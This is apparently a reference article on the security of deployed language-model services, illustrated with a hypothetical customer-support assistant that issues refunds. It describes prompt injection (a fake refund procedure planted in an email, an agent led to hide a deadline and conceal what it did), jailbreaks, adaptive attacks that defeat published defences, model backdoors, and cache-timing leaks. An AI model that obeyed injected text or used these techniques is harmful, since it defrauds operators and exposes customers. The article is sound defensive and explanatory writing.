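# Security of AI systems at inference time, and its overlap with operations and maintenance

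## What happens when a deployed model answers a query?

Inference means running a trained machine-learning model on an input to produce an output. Inference-time security protects against attacks made through the model's inputs, outputs and observable behaviour while it answers queries. These attacks don't require breaking into the system, and many require only the ability to send it a question or leave a document where it will pick it up. The system is exposed for as long as it is in service, so inference-time security overlaps with operation and maintenance, the period after release in which an organisation monitors, repairs, updates and finally retires the system.

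ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, defines a model as a mathematical construct that generates a prediction from input data. A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change when the model answers a query. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers usually bill by the token. ETSI takes its definition of inference from logic, where it means drawing conclusions from known premises, and notes that the word covers both the process and its result. Engineers who serve language models use it more narrowly, to mean the computation.

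Few organisations have the hardware and staff to run a large model, so most rent one. A model provider hosts it behind an application programming interface (API), the set of tools and protocols that lets one program call another.

### The support assistant and the parties around it

A company that sells kitchen appliances might answer its customers through a support assistant. The assistant reads incoming emails, consults internal documents such as the returns policy, writes replies and can issue refunds. The company built this application, which calls another company's commercial model over an API for each answer. The company is the operator, which means it builds the application and runs it from day to day. It is also a tenant of the model provider, one of many customers whose requests share the same software and hardware.

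*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) sorts deployed language models into chatbots, integrated applications and agents. A chatbot's user has full control over what the model receives. In an integrated application, a program turns the user's input into a query for the model. An agent can also act, by calling tools or querying databases. The support assistant is an integrated application when it drafts a reply and an agent when it pays out a refund.

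Research on attacking and defending such services has developed in separate groups, each of which assumes a different attacker. Researchers who study jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce what its provider's policy forbids) assume a malicious user and an honest provider. Cryptographers who develop private inference distrust the provider. Researchers who study prompt injection (input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's) worry about a third party. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines these assumptions in one five-layer framework and uses it to classify 120 studies.

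| Layer | What it contains | Who runs it for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply and customization | Training data, base model, fine-tuned variants | Model provider |
| Inference runtime | Serving software, scheduler, cache, shared processors | Model provider |
| Interface and metering | API gateway, rate limits, content policy, billing | Model provider |
| Context assembly | System prompt, document retrieval, memory, tool code | Operator |
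| Output and downstream use | Replies, refunds, text that leaves the system | Operator's systems and the customer's inbox |

Five trust boundaries separate parties that have reason to distrust one another. The client boundary separates the API from its callers, and the tenant boundary separates customers who share the runtime. The privilege boundary separates the operator's instructions, the user's words and third-party documents, which all appear in the same assembled text. The provider boundary separates the customer from the provider and any reseller in between, and the supply-chain boundary separates the provider from its suppliers of data, model files and software. Zhou and colleagues then define six classes of adversary by the boundaries they cross and the access they have. The last column of the table below applies these classes to the assistant.

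| Adversary | Access | Boundary crossed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends text and sees answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Client, privilege | A customer who coaxes the assistant into revealing its instructions |
| Customization user | Uploads fine-tuning data through the API | Client | Someone with access to the company's fine-tuning account |
| Content injector | Controls documents, web pages, emails or tool responses | Privilege | The author of a doctored attachment |
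| Side-channel observer | Measures timing in the shared runtime, or watches encrypted traffic | Tenant, client | Another tenant of the same provider |
| Provider or intermediary | Sees prompts, outputs and serving configuration | Provider | A reseller that swaps in a cheaper model |
| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files or the code that loads them | Supply chain | The publisher of a poisoned dataset |

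The classes are not listed in order of strength. A side-channel observer can watch other tenants but cannot see any content. The provider sees everything inside its own service but nothing on the customer's machines. One person can also belong to several classes.

### One email, from inbox to invoice

A customer emails a company to say that her blender arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. The operator's application retrieves her order record and the returns policy from the company's files, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The application then joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the email and the retrieved documents. A chat template supplied with the model adds markers that show who is speaking, as *BlockJack* (2026) describes, and the combined text becomes one sequence of tokens.

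The privilege boundary runs through this sequence, and it is the weakest of the five. Zhou and colleagues rank the operator's instructions above the user's input and the user's input above third-party content, but they note that nothing in current models enforces this ranking. The model receives all three as a single sequence of tokens. The email is hard to rank because it can count as a user's request or as text of unknown origin, and it may quote or attach material that the customer never wrote. The assets at risk are the system prompt, the customer's personal data, the internal documents and the assistant's behaviour. The likely attackers are the content injector and the query-only user.

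The application now sends the assembled text to the provider's API gateway, along with a secret key that identifies the company's account. The gateway authenticates the caller and applies rate limits and content policies. The request has crossed both the client boundary and the provider boundary, since the company has given its customer's data to another firm, or to two firms if it buys access through a reseller. Attackers have reason to steal the key because it gives them access to the company's quota. An observer on the network cannot read the encrypted traffic but can see the timing and size of its packets.

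Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, point out that a provider tells tenants apart only by account. If the appliance company has ten thousand customers, the provider sees them all as one tenant. Separating accounts therefore does not protect these customers from each other unless the operator gives the provider information that distinguishes them.

After passing the gateway, the request waits in a queue for the serving software, which loads the model, schedules requests and returns outputs. Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of ten mainstream schedulers and found that all of them work in steps. In each step, the scheduler picks a batch of requests, runs the model once over the batch and releases the results. A token budget caps the work in each step. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, allowed 2,048 tokens and 256 sequences per step by default on the processor they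 tested. Requests already under way go first, and each one that is generating its answer uses one token of the budget. New requests use the rest in order of arrival. vLLM needs at least three steps to process a 5,000-token prompt from the support assistant, and may need more if other tenants' requests use part of the budget.

The engine starts each step as soon as the last one ends, provided work is waiting. Because tenants share the engine, one tenant's request can change how soon another's answer arrives. Sharing makes the service cheaper, but it also creates the tenant boundary. The assets at this boundary are the privacy of other people's prompts and the speed of the service, and a side-channel observer needs only an account and a way to time responses. Sun and Xiao's survey covers engines whose code outsiders can read. Large commercial providers mostly keep their code private, so it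 is harder to say how closely their engines follow the same pattern.

The model answers a query in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, and in decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the sequence used to compute the next. The model also computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses again for all later tokens. The software stores these in memory as the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for each new token.

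The savings can extend from one request to another. The same opening tokens always give the same keys and values, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, so an engine can store them once and reuse them for any request that begins alike. This reuse is called prefix caching. The engine cuts the text into blocks and labels each with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents:

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

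Because each label includes the one before it, a match has to start at the first token and ends at the first block that differs. vLLM's blocks hold 16 tokens. If every support request opens with the same 1,000 tokens of template and instructions, the engine can take 62 full blocks, or 992 tokens, from the cache and compute only the rest. If a word in the first line of the system prompt changed, none of the 62 blocks would match.

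These labels don't record who sent the text. Commercial APIs therefore limit reuse of cached blocks to an organisation, workspace or account, according to Sun and Xiao. A cache shared more widely can reveal, through response times, what others have sent. vLLM lets an operator limit reuse by adding a secret value to the labels. Providers say they keep cached blocks for between five minutes and 24 hours.

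The model's weights and the libraries that load them come from the model-supply layer. A supply-chain attacker who tampered with either did so long before the email arrived, but the effects appear only when the model answers.

A guardrail may inspect tokens as the model generates them. Guardrails are checks that block or alter a model's inputs or outputs; the provider can run one at the gateway and the operator another in its own application. Some APIs also return the probabilities of candidate tokens with the text. Zhou and colleagues report that attackers who could only query commercial models used such outputs to recover part of the models' weights, after which providers restricted the feature.

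In the blender case, the model outputs a request to issue a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, either the operator's code or the provider's servers carry it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. Here the company's code issues the refund, so it is the last place to block the payment. The result of the refund call enters the context and the model runs again to write the reply, so a single email can set off several rounds of inference. Each tool result gives a content injector another way to get text into the context, and a successful injection can now cost the company money rather than only produce a bad paragraph.

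Finally, the provider counts the tokens and adds them to the company's bill, and both firms may log the exchange. The logs hold the customer's complaint, her address and whatever the application retrieved, so they are as sensitive as the originals. Billing also makes the provider or intermediary a possible adversary, because the company contracted for a particular model at a particular price, but its only information about what the provider ran and how many tokens the work took comes through the interface. Zhou and colleagues call it service integrity when the model served and the usage billed match the contract.

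Zhou and colleagues also combine several of these attacks in a hypothetical example that resembles the support assistant. In it, a retrieval application reaches a commercial API through an intermediary. Instructions on an attacker's web page enter through retrieval, and the application sends its context to an address the attacker controls. Another tenant recovers the system prompt from cache timing, and the intermediary substitutes a cheaper model and overcounts the tokens. The survey lists at least one test on a production service for each kind of attack in the example. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a defence tested at a single boundary offers little assurance for the whole application.

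### Where inference falls in the life cycle

Guidance on AI security usually groups its advice by the stages of a system's life. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the British and American cyber security agencies (NCSC and CISA) with partners from 16 other countries, has four stages. ETSI's guidance has five and matches them to the stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terminology, where maintenance is called "operations and monitoring".

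| NCSC and CISA | ETSI | ISO/IEC 22989, as ETSI maps it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Secure design | Design and development |
| Secure development | Secure development | Design and development |
| Secure deployment | Secure deployment | Deployment |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Secure maintenance | Operations and monitoring |
| No separate stage | Secure end of life | Retirement |

NCSC and CISA mention decommissioning, but within their advice on development. Other sources divide the lifecycle differently. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* has three stages and puts integration, deployment and monitoring under "Operate". Moia and colleagues use two stages, development and operation.

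None of these schemes has a stage called inference, and a separate stage is unnecessary because inference is an activity that occurs during several stages. Developers run the model on queries they choose during testing. From release onward, it also answers queries from outsiders, and this continues throughout operation and maintenance until someone switches the system off.

The guidelines have to split the protection of this one activity across several headings. NCSC and CISA put controls on the query interface under deployment and the logging of inference requests under operation and maintenance, though both apply to the same query within moments of each other. ETSI lists limits on the rate of API calls under development. If a company gave each chapter to a different team, the team running the gateway could easily never see the logs.

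Routine maintenance can also change which attacks work. Suppose the appliance company rewrites its system prompt in March to cover a new range of ovens. The assistant then handles every email under different instructions, so a trick that failed in February may work. Queries can also affect maintenance. Moia and colleagues describe an operation phase in which monitoring gathers user feedback and new data for further fine-tuning. If the company fine-tunes its model this way, an email that the assistant answered in May can affect the weights it runs on in June.

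## How does inference-time security differ from infrastructure security?

Deployment infrastructure is the machines, networks, credentials and software on which a model runs. An infrastructure attack exploits a fault in one of these. An inference-time attack instead works through what the model reads, writes or reveals while it answers queries, although a single email can carry both kinds of attack.

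Suppose the customer with the cracked blender attaches a photograph. An attacker could write instructions into such a picture, and a model that reads images might follow them, which would be a prompt injection. An attacker could also send a deliberately malformed image file. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in the serving engine vLLM that such a file could exploit. From version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, vLLM answered an invalid image with an error message that disclosed a memory address. Combined with another flaw in an image decoder, this could let the sender run code on the server. Upgrading vLLM fixes the leak but does not stop a model from following instructions written in a picture.

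This difference suggests asking whether an attack would still succeed if every server were patched and correctly configured. If so, the weakness lies in inference; otherwise, it lies in infrastructure. This working test comes from this reference, not from any standard.

The newest version of a program can be unsafe, so "patched" has to mean that the software works as its developers intended. On 7 October 2026, the latest release of LMCache, a caching program for model servers, had a critical flaw and no fix. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to model providers, as if they were normal releases. "Correctly configured" likewise requires the software to apply its settings. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, vLLM versions from 0.10.1 until 0.18.0 could run code from a model's repository even when the operator had explicitly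 forbidden it.

| | Inference-time weakness | Infrastructure weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model's learned behaviour, or a shared design that works as intended | A coding error, missing authentication, an unsafe setting, a tampered package or a leaked key |
| Entry point | A query, a document the model reads, or observation of its answers and timing | Usually a network port, model file, software package or credential; sometimes a query |
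| Repeatability | Varies, because the same input can produce different answers and an attacker can reword a blocked one | Usually high on an affected version, though some bugs appear only under a particular load |
| Detection | Requests look valid, so the evidence lies in their content or in patterns across many of them | Version numbers and settings reveal exposure, but may not reveal whether anyone has exploited it |
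| Repair | Filters, narrower permissions or retraining, which usually lower the success rate | A patch, changed setting or new key, which can remove the particular flaw |
| Who can act | The model provider for the model and gateway; the operator for documents, tools and permissions | The developers who write the fix and whoever runs the affected server |

In practice, the two differ most in how problems are repaired. Lee (2026) points out in *Inference-Layer Security* that a provider cannot change the tendencies a model acquired in training without a costly retraining run. A serving bug may need only a few changed lines of code. But the appliance company cannot install a fix on its provider's servers, and it may not know which serving software they run.

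### Flaws in serving software

Ollama is an open-source program that organisations use to run language models on their own machines. In May 2026 the data-security company Cyera announced a flaw in it, CVE-2026-7482, in which the program reads beyond the memory set aside for a model file (an out-of-bounds read). Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) warns that an attacker without a password could obtain users' messages, system prompts and any API keys held in the server's memory.

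The appliance company's developers might use Ollama to test new instructions on real customer emails. If outsiders could reach that server, the leak might expose the emails and the key to the company's account with its commercial provider. The attacker would not need the model to reveal anything, so even a model that refused every improper request would offer no protection.

Cyera gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10. A copy of the CVE record, Arawa's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), lists that score under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system and 8.8 under version 4.0. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the public internet, but does not explain in its notice how it counted them. Some of those servers may have been upgraded, so the estimate is not a count of vulnerable servers.

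The sources disagree about why so many servers were reachable. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections on every network interface by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* states that the default accepts connections only from the same machine, but that many operators use a documented setting that opens it to others. By NVD's account, operators caused most of the exposure by changing this setting and could have prevented it by keeping the default. Version 0.17.1 fixes the memory error in either case. Updating does not protect secrets that have already leaked, so Cyera advises owners of exposed servers to replace their keys as well.

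The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that the Windows version of Ollama didn't check an update's digital signature before installing it. An attacker who controlled the update server could combine this with a second flaw to run code every time the user logged in. Both flaws were still unpatched then, more than 90 days after researchers at the firm Striga disclosed them.

LMCache speeds up engines such as vLLM by storing and sharing their KV caches, and it can run as a separate server that several machines use. In the flaw CVE-2026-105192, that server accepted messages without authentication and unpacked some of them with pickle, a Python data format that can carry code and run it during unpacking. Anyone who could connect to the server could therefore run commands on it, which gave an attacker more than access to memory.

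The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a flaw that the security company JFrog disclosed on 7 October. JFrog scored it at 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach. LMCache accepts only local connections by default, but its example for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, opened the server on every network interface, so operators who followed the example would have exposed their servers. JFrog's advisory included no way for operators to check whether they had already been attacked.

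The flaw had been present since version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, and no fix existed on the day of disclosure. By 16 October, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as the fix. Part of that page is machine-generated analysis, but its range of affected versions is labelled as coming from GitHub's advisory database. According to OffSeq, the new version replaces pickle with a safer format and no longer runs the official containers with full administrative rights.

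Other serving programs already had the same flaw. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack used pickle to unpack data that arrived over a network. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports that they then found nearly the same code in other engines, and that in some cases developers had copied it line for line. In November 2025, The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* reported that Nvidia and Modular had fixed their engines, SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve had no fix. vLLM still contained the faulty code but used a different engine by default.

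The same class of bug appeared again in 2026. *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, records it in ktransformers with a severity of 9.3. VulnCheck's *lmdeploy remote code execution via unsafe pickle deserialization* describes it in LMDeploy, where it affects only deployments that split serving across several engines. These later cases may be independent mistakes rather than copies. Either way, a patch for one engine does not fix the others, so an organisation that runs several has to check each one.

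### Model files, packages and stolen keys

Attackers can also reach a server through a model its owner chooses to install. The common PyTorch model formats build on pickle, so loading a downloaded model can run code written by its publisher. Formats and settings that forbid such code reduce the danger only if the serving software enforces them. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a check in vLLM that failed to enforce such a restriction before version 0.22.0. An attacker could publish a malicious model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and run code on a vLLM server that loaded it.

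A model file can also be harmful without containing any such code. Lee cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 doctored training documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. The backdoor would still work on a perfectly maintained server. Under the patched-server test, hidden code in a model file is therefore an infrastructure weakness and hidden behaviour in the model's weights is an inference weakness, even if the same publisher put both there.

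LiteLLM, a gateway that lets an application call many providers' models through a single interface, shows how much one installed package can expose, because it usually holds the keys for all of them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that a group known as TeamPCP attacked the project's supply chain in March 2026. Malicious versions of LiteLLM then appeared on the Python Package Index, where developers normally download it. According to Lee, the attackers had placed a credential-stealing program in builds of both LiteLLM and the security scanner Trivy, and it took secrets for Amazon's cloud service and GitHub.

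An operator who followed the usual advice to update promptly could have installed the malware during the attack. Checking for known vulnerabilities would not have helped, because a newly tampered package has no CVE entry yet. The operator needed a way to verify that the package came from the project's real source code.

Attackers have since exploited ordinary bugs in LiteLLM too. One, CVE-2026-42271, allowed anyone with a valid gateway key, even one with few privileges, to run commands on the machine that hosted the gateway. The US cyber security agency CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were using it, and gave federal agencies until 22 June to deal with it. Help Net Security noted that no details of the attacks were public. In October the security company Check Point described two more flaws. One could give an ordinary user administrative control, and the other could send providers'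 keys to a server the attacker chose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports that version 1.83.9 fixes both.

Those keys are valuable because they give billable access to AI providers without further authentication, according to Check Point, as quoted in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. If a thief used the appliance company's key, the provider's gateway would accept the requests as the company's own, and the provider would bill the company for them.

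Criminals also sell such access to others. Lee describes an operation that Pillar Security observed using honeypots, which are decoy servers meant to attract attackers. The decoys recorded nearly 39,000 attack sessions over 40 days, or about 972 a day. Attackers first misused a credential after nine minutes, and they sold access through a marketplace on Telegram and Discord. The session count covers only activity against decoys, so it doesn't show how many real organisations lost access or how many people bought it. The nine-minute figure is more useful to an operator because it suggests that a weekly review of keys would come far too late.

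Credentials are part of the infrastructure, so a leaked key violates the "correctly configured" condition even if no software is at fault. But an attacker who has the key sends normal queries, so the provider may first notice the theft through a change in usage, with the same tools it uses to spot inference-time abuse.

### Fuzzing a server with valid requests

The flaws described so far mostly involve malformed files, missing passwords or tampered packages. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures that valid requests can cause when they overlap. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to expose bugs. Conventional fuzzers alter individual files or messages, but a scheduler bug may appear only when several harmless requests arrive in a particular order.

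Their tool, GRIEF, therefore generates whole timelines of requests. Each timeline specifies when a client sends, cancels or abandons a request, how long the prompt is, and which requests share text. GRIEF runs the timeline on a live server and watches for delays, failures and unusual use of the cache. It keeps the timelines that strain the server or produce odd results, changes their timing or contents, and runs them again. It can also splice two timelines together so that one fills the cache just before the other puts it under pressure.

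Language models make the results hard to judge, since a changed answer may be harmless variation. GRIEF replays each suspicious timeline with random sampling turned off and finds the first position at which the new answer differs from the original. It then compares the two tokens at that position:

Δ = log P(new token) − log P(original token)

Both probabilities come from the replay. If the original token is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near tie. For example, invented probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 give a Δ of about 0.02, which is a near tie. If the original token has a probability of only 0.001 on replay, Δ is about 6, and something other than chance probably produced it the first time. If an engine reports cache events, GRIEF can also inspect them directly. It files an anomaly only if at least two thirds of the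 repeat runs reproduce the anomaly.

Zhao and colleagues ran the fuzzer for eight hours each on two open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, using a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type accounts for only 13. The engines' developers had confirmed ten, two of which had CVE numbers.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another's state | 5 | 2 | 7 |
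| One request severely slows others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The server crashes or stops responding | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first type is the most worrying for the support assistant because nothing appears to go wrong. To measure its effect, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered a cache bug, with ten trials in each condition. On one problem, the model gave the correct answer, 87, every time the problem ran alone, but answered 63 every time the trigger was present. The wrong answer was fluent and properly formatted, and the server reported no error. A similar fault in the support assistant could produce a polite reply with the wrong refund amount.

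When the experimenters replaced the trigger text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical. The attacker's words had no influence on the result, so this was not prompt injection. The attack could disturb other people's requests, but the attacker could not choose a victim or dictate the answer.

The slowdown was equally hard to see from the server's error messages. Eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM while a ninth repeatedly sent a valid but disruptive request, one at a time. The median wait for a first token rose from 12.1 milliseconds to 18.8 seconds, roughly 1,550 times as long, though the paper elsewhere gives the increase as 1,361 times. The 18.8-second median covers only the 16 requests that received any answer during the 47 minutes of interference, compared with 3,618 completed in the baseline period. Service returned to normal when the ninth client stopped.

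The fuzzer found a crash in SGLang in about two minutes. The crash was triggered by requests for a base model and for two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise the model. The engine accepted each type of request on its own, but a certain mixture under heavy load caused a mismatch between its record of active adapters and the adapters it had loaded, and the process stopped.

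All of these attacks use the public query interface, so sorting them by entry point would class them as inference attacks. Under the patched-server test, the cache bug and the crash belong to infrastructure, because correct code would prevent them. The study found such bugs in two widely used engines. It gives no estimate for commercial services, since the researchers tested only servers they controlled. Severity elsewhere depends on how a provider separates tenants, limits request rates and monitors its systems.

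### Where the patched-server test strains

A shared cache can leak information through response times even when it works as its developers intended. Giving each tenant a different secret value in vLLM's cache labels prevents this, but the engine then has to reprocess text that the tenants have in common. Whether the leak passes the patched-server test depends on whether a "correctly configured" server must separate tenants this way. It is reasonable to decide this by what the provider has promised. Sharing is a configuration error if the provider promised separate caches, but the leak is an inference-time security problem if the service openly relies on sharing.

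An ordinary bug can expose the same cache. On 6 October 2026, a GitHub user alleged that LMCache allowed access to different tenants' cached data without a login. The Hacker News reported that the maintainers had not confirmed the claim. If the claim is correct, a patch could close that route without fixing the timing leak. The protective secret can also introduce a bug. Before vLLM 0.30.0, a malformed value in that field could crash some servers that used LMCache.

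Attacks on request scheduling raise a similar difficulty. On a shared engine, a demanding request can delay others even if the code has no bugs. The slowdown that Zhao and colleagues measured went beyond this queueing, because the operating system repeatedly suspended the part of vLLM that drives every request, leaving the graphics processor idle. Better code could presumably reduce that effect, but tenants would still have to share the processor. Developers had confirmed all seven corruption findings but only two of the four slowdowns. Some reports may have been awaiting review, but it is also harder to agree on when a demanding request counts as a bug.

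The test also sorts attacks by their cause rather than by what the victim loses. The Ollama flaw can expose a system prompt, and so can a customer who coaxes the assistant into repeating its instructions. The company loses the same secret in both cases, even though the first requires an upgrade and the second requires changes to the assistant. Similarly, a server bug that exposed stored logs could release thousands of customers' messages to someone who had never sent the model a query. Those customers would need the same warning and protection as if the assistant had revealed their messages.

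### Four stages instead of two categories

Lee's September 2026 paper divides the defence of a running service into four stages. Deployment covers the software supply chain, and serving covers the infrastructure that handles requests. The request stage covers individual prompts and answers, and the session stage covers a user's behaviour over a series of them. Two earlier stages cover training, where Lee lists no defence that a provider can apply at run time. The last column below adds the result of the patched-server test.

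| Stage | Attacks | Defences | Patched-server test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Tampered packages, credential-stealing software | Lists of software components, signed images, reproducible builds | Infrastructure |
| Serving | Cache leaks between tenants, theft and use of credentials | Tenant isolation, key rotation, checks on server certificates, rate limits | Mostly infrastructure; cache leaks depend on their cause |
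| Request | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, probing | Filters on prompts and answers | Inference |
| Session | Distillation, denial of service, misuse of agents | Analysis of behaviour, graduated restrictions | Mostly inference; some slowdowns come from bugs |

Weaknesses in deployment need different fixes from weaknesses in serving. Signed software would help the appliance company detect a tampered copy of LiteLLM, but it would not stop someone from using a key an employee had accidentally published. Replacing the key would stop that person, but it would offer little lasting protection if the malware were still on the gateway.

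Sessions matter because an attack may contain no objectionable request. Lee argues that a single prompt carries almost no information about intent, since one that sets off a safety filter could be a researcher's test, a typing error or the start of an attack. The timing of requests and the build-up of refusals are more informative. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is an example of an attack that may consist of ordinary requests. Lee cites Anthropic's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so even a whole session might look unremarkable. Lee therefore leaves campaigns that combine several kinds of attack to a higher level of analysis that compares accounts.

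The stages also help a provider decide who should respond. Lee's hypothetical company sends stolen keys to its security team, floods of requests to platform integrity, jailbreaks to trust and safety, and distillation to its legal and policy staff. The patched-server test has only two results, so it cannot sort attacks this way, but each team can use it to decide whether to look for a faulty component or expect the attack to work on a healthy system.

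The scheme is a way to organise defences, and Lee's experiment tests only one part of it, a detector at the session stage, using synthetic data. The scheme is also written from the provider's point of view and has no stage for the operator's application. In the support assistant, that application selects the documents given to the model and issues the refund, so the appliance company would have to add its own stage between the model's answer and the payment.

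## How can hostile input change what a model does?

Someone who controls only a model's input can make a classifier choose the wrong label (an adversarial example), make a chat model produce forbidden material (a jailbreak), or make an assistant follow a stranger's instructions (a prompt injection). All three attacks can succeed on a fully patched server. Moia and colleagues observe that writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the two attacks have different victims and need different defences.

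An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier err. Suppose the appliance company used an image classifier, f, to decide whether a photograph shows a cracked blender. For a photograph x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the classifier's error L:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change to an image too slight for a person to notice. With a copy of the classifier, a program can calculate how to change each pixel to cause an error. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple programs of this kind, which need little computation, broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. One well-known method sends a language model 512 queries at each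 of 500 steps, a total of 256,000, to find a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people working by trial and error still routinely do better than automated searches at attacking language models.

Zhou and colleagues report two explanations from earlier research for why jailbreaks work. Training a model to be helpful can conflict with training it to refuse, and safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand.

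Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the user overrides the operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, someone else plants instructions in a document, web page or email that the application later passes to the model. The attacker may want something that the provider doesn't forbid. For example, a customer support assistant may be allowed to issue refunds, and a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to stop a fraudulent one.

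### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, whereas a program that queries a database can send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Certain markers in the chat template give the text after them more authority, but only because the model learned during training to give that text more weight. This is a statistical tendency, and an attacker can exploit it with text that resembles a system instruction.

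The assistant has to act on some of what it reads, so better markers would not solve the problem. A customer who writes "please refund my card" is giving an instruction, and a model that ignored every instruction in an email would be useless for support. The operator wants the model to accept this request but reject a similar one for somebody else's money. The difference is whether the sender has the authority to make the request, and the text may contain no evidence of that.

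Suppose an email about a cracked blender includes a paragraph, written to look like the company's refund procedure, that tells the assistant to refund a more expensive order to a different card. If the model mistakes this for the real procedure, it outputs a refund request with the attacker's amount and card number. The request has the correct format, so the company's code issues the refund unless it checks those details. The model's reply to the email may mention only the blender.

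The injection is direct if the customer wrote the paragraph herself, and indirect if she unknowingly forwarded it in a repair shop's leaflet, in which case she may also be a victim. Injected text could also lead the assistant to disclose another customer's address, state a false warranty term, or generate needless text at the company's expense.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that included a similar email case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email leads it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the final answer also concealed what had happened. Users seldom read an agent's full record of actions, so an answer that looks normal can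 hide the damage for a long time.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed collection of old attacks. The results are usually very different under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. They used automated searches that learned from each failure and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

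| Approach | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Optimised safety prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
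| Comparing two runs of the model | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested them on different tasks. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, and some of the searches received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The experiment tested whether a determined attacker could get past a defence, so a rate of 95% does not mean that 95% of hostile emails would succeed against an ordinary company. A defence that withstands an automated test may still fail against people. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

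An earlier study had found the same weakness. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), by Zhan and colleagues, tested eight defences on two kinds of agent and bypassed all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than ordinary attacks did on agents with no defence. Even so, adaptive testing remains uncommon. Of the 20 defences of model behaviour that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, five had undergone a full adaptive evaluation, seven a partial one and eight none.

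### Training the model to rank instructions

A developer can train a model to favour the system prompt over the user's messages, and those over text returned by tools. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source. Two related methods, StruQ and SecAlign, mark off data with reserved delimiters and train the model to ignore any instructions inside that data.

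This adds little work to each query, but only the organisation that trains the model can do it. The appliance company has to accept whatever ranking its provider has taught the model. Jatmo is an exception. It takes a base model that has never learned to follow instructions and trains it for a single task. A company could use it to sort emails into complaints and enquiries. The resulting model would be less likely to obey commands injected into an email, but it could not hold a conversation.

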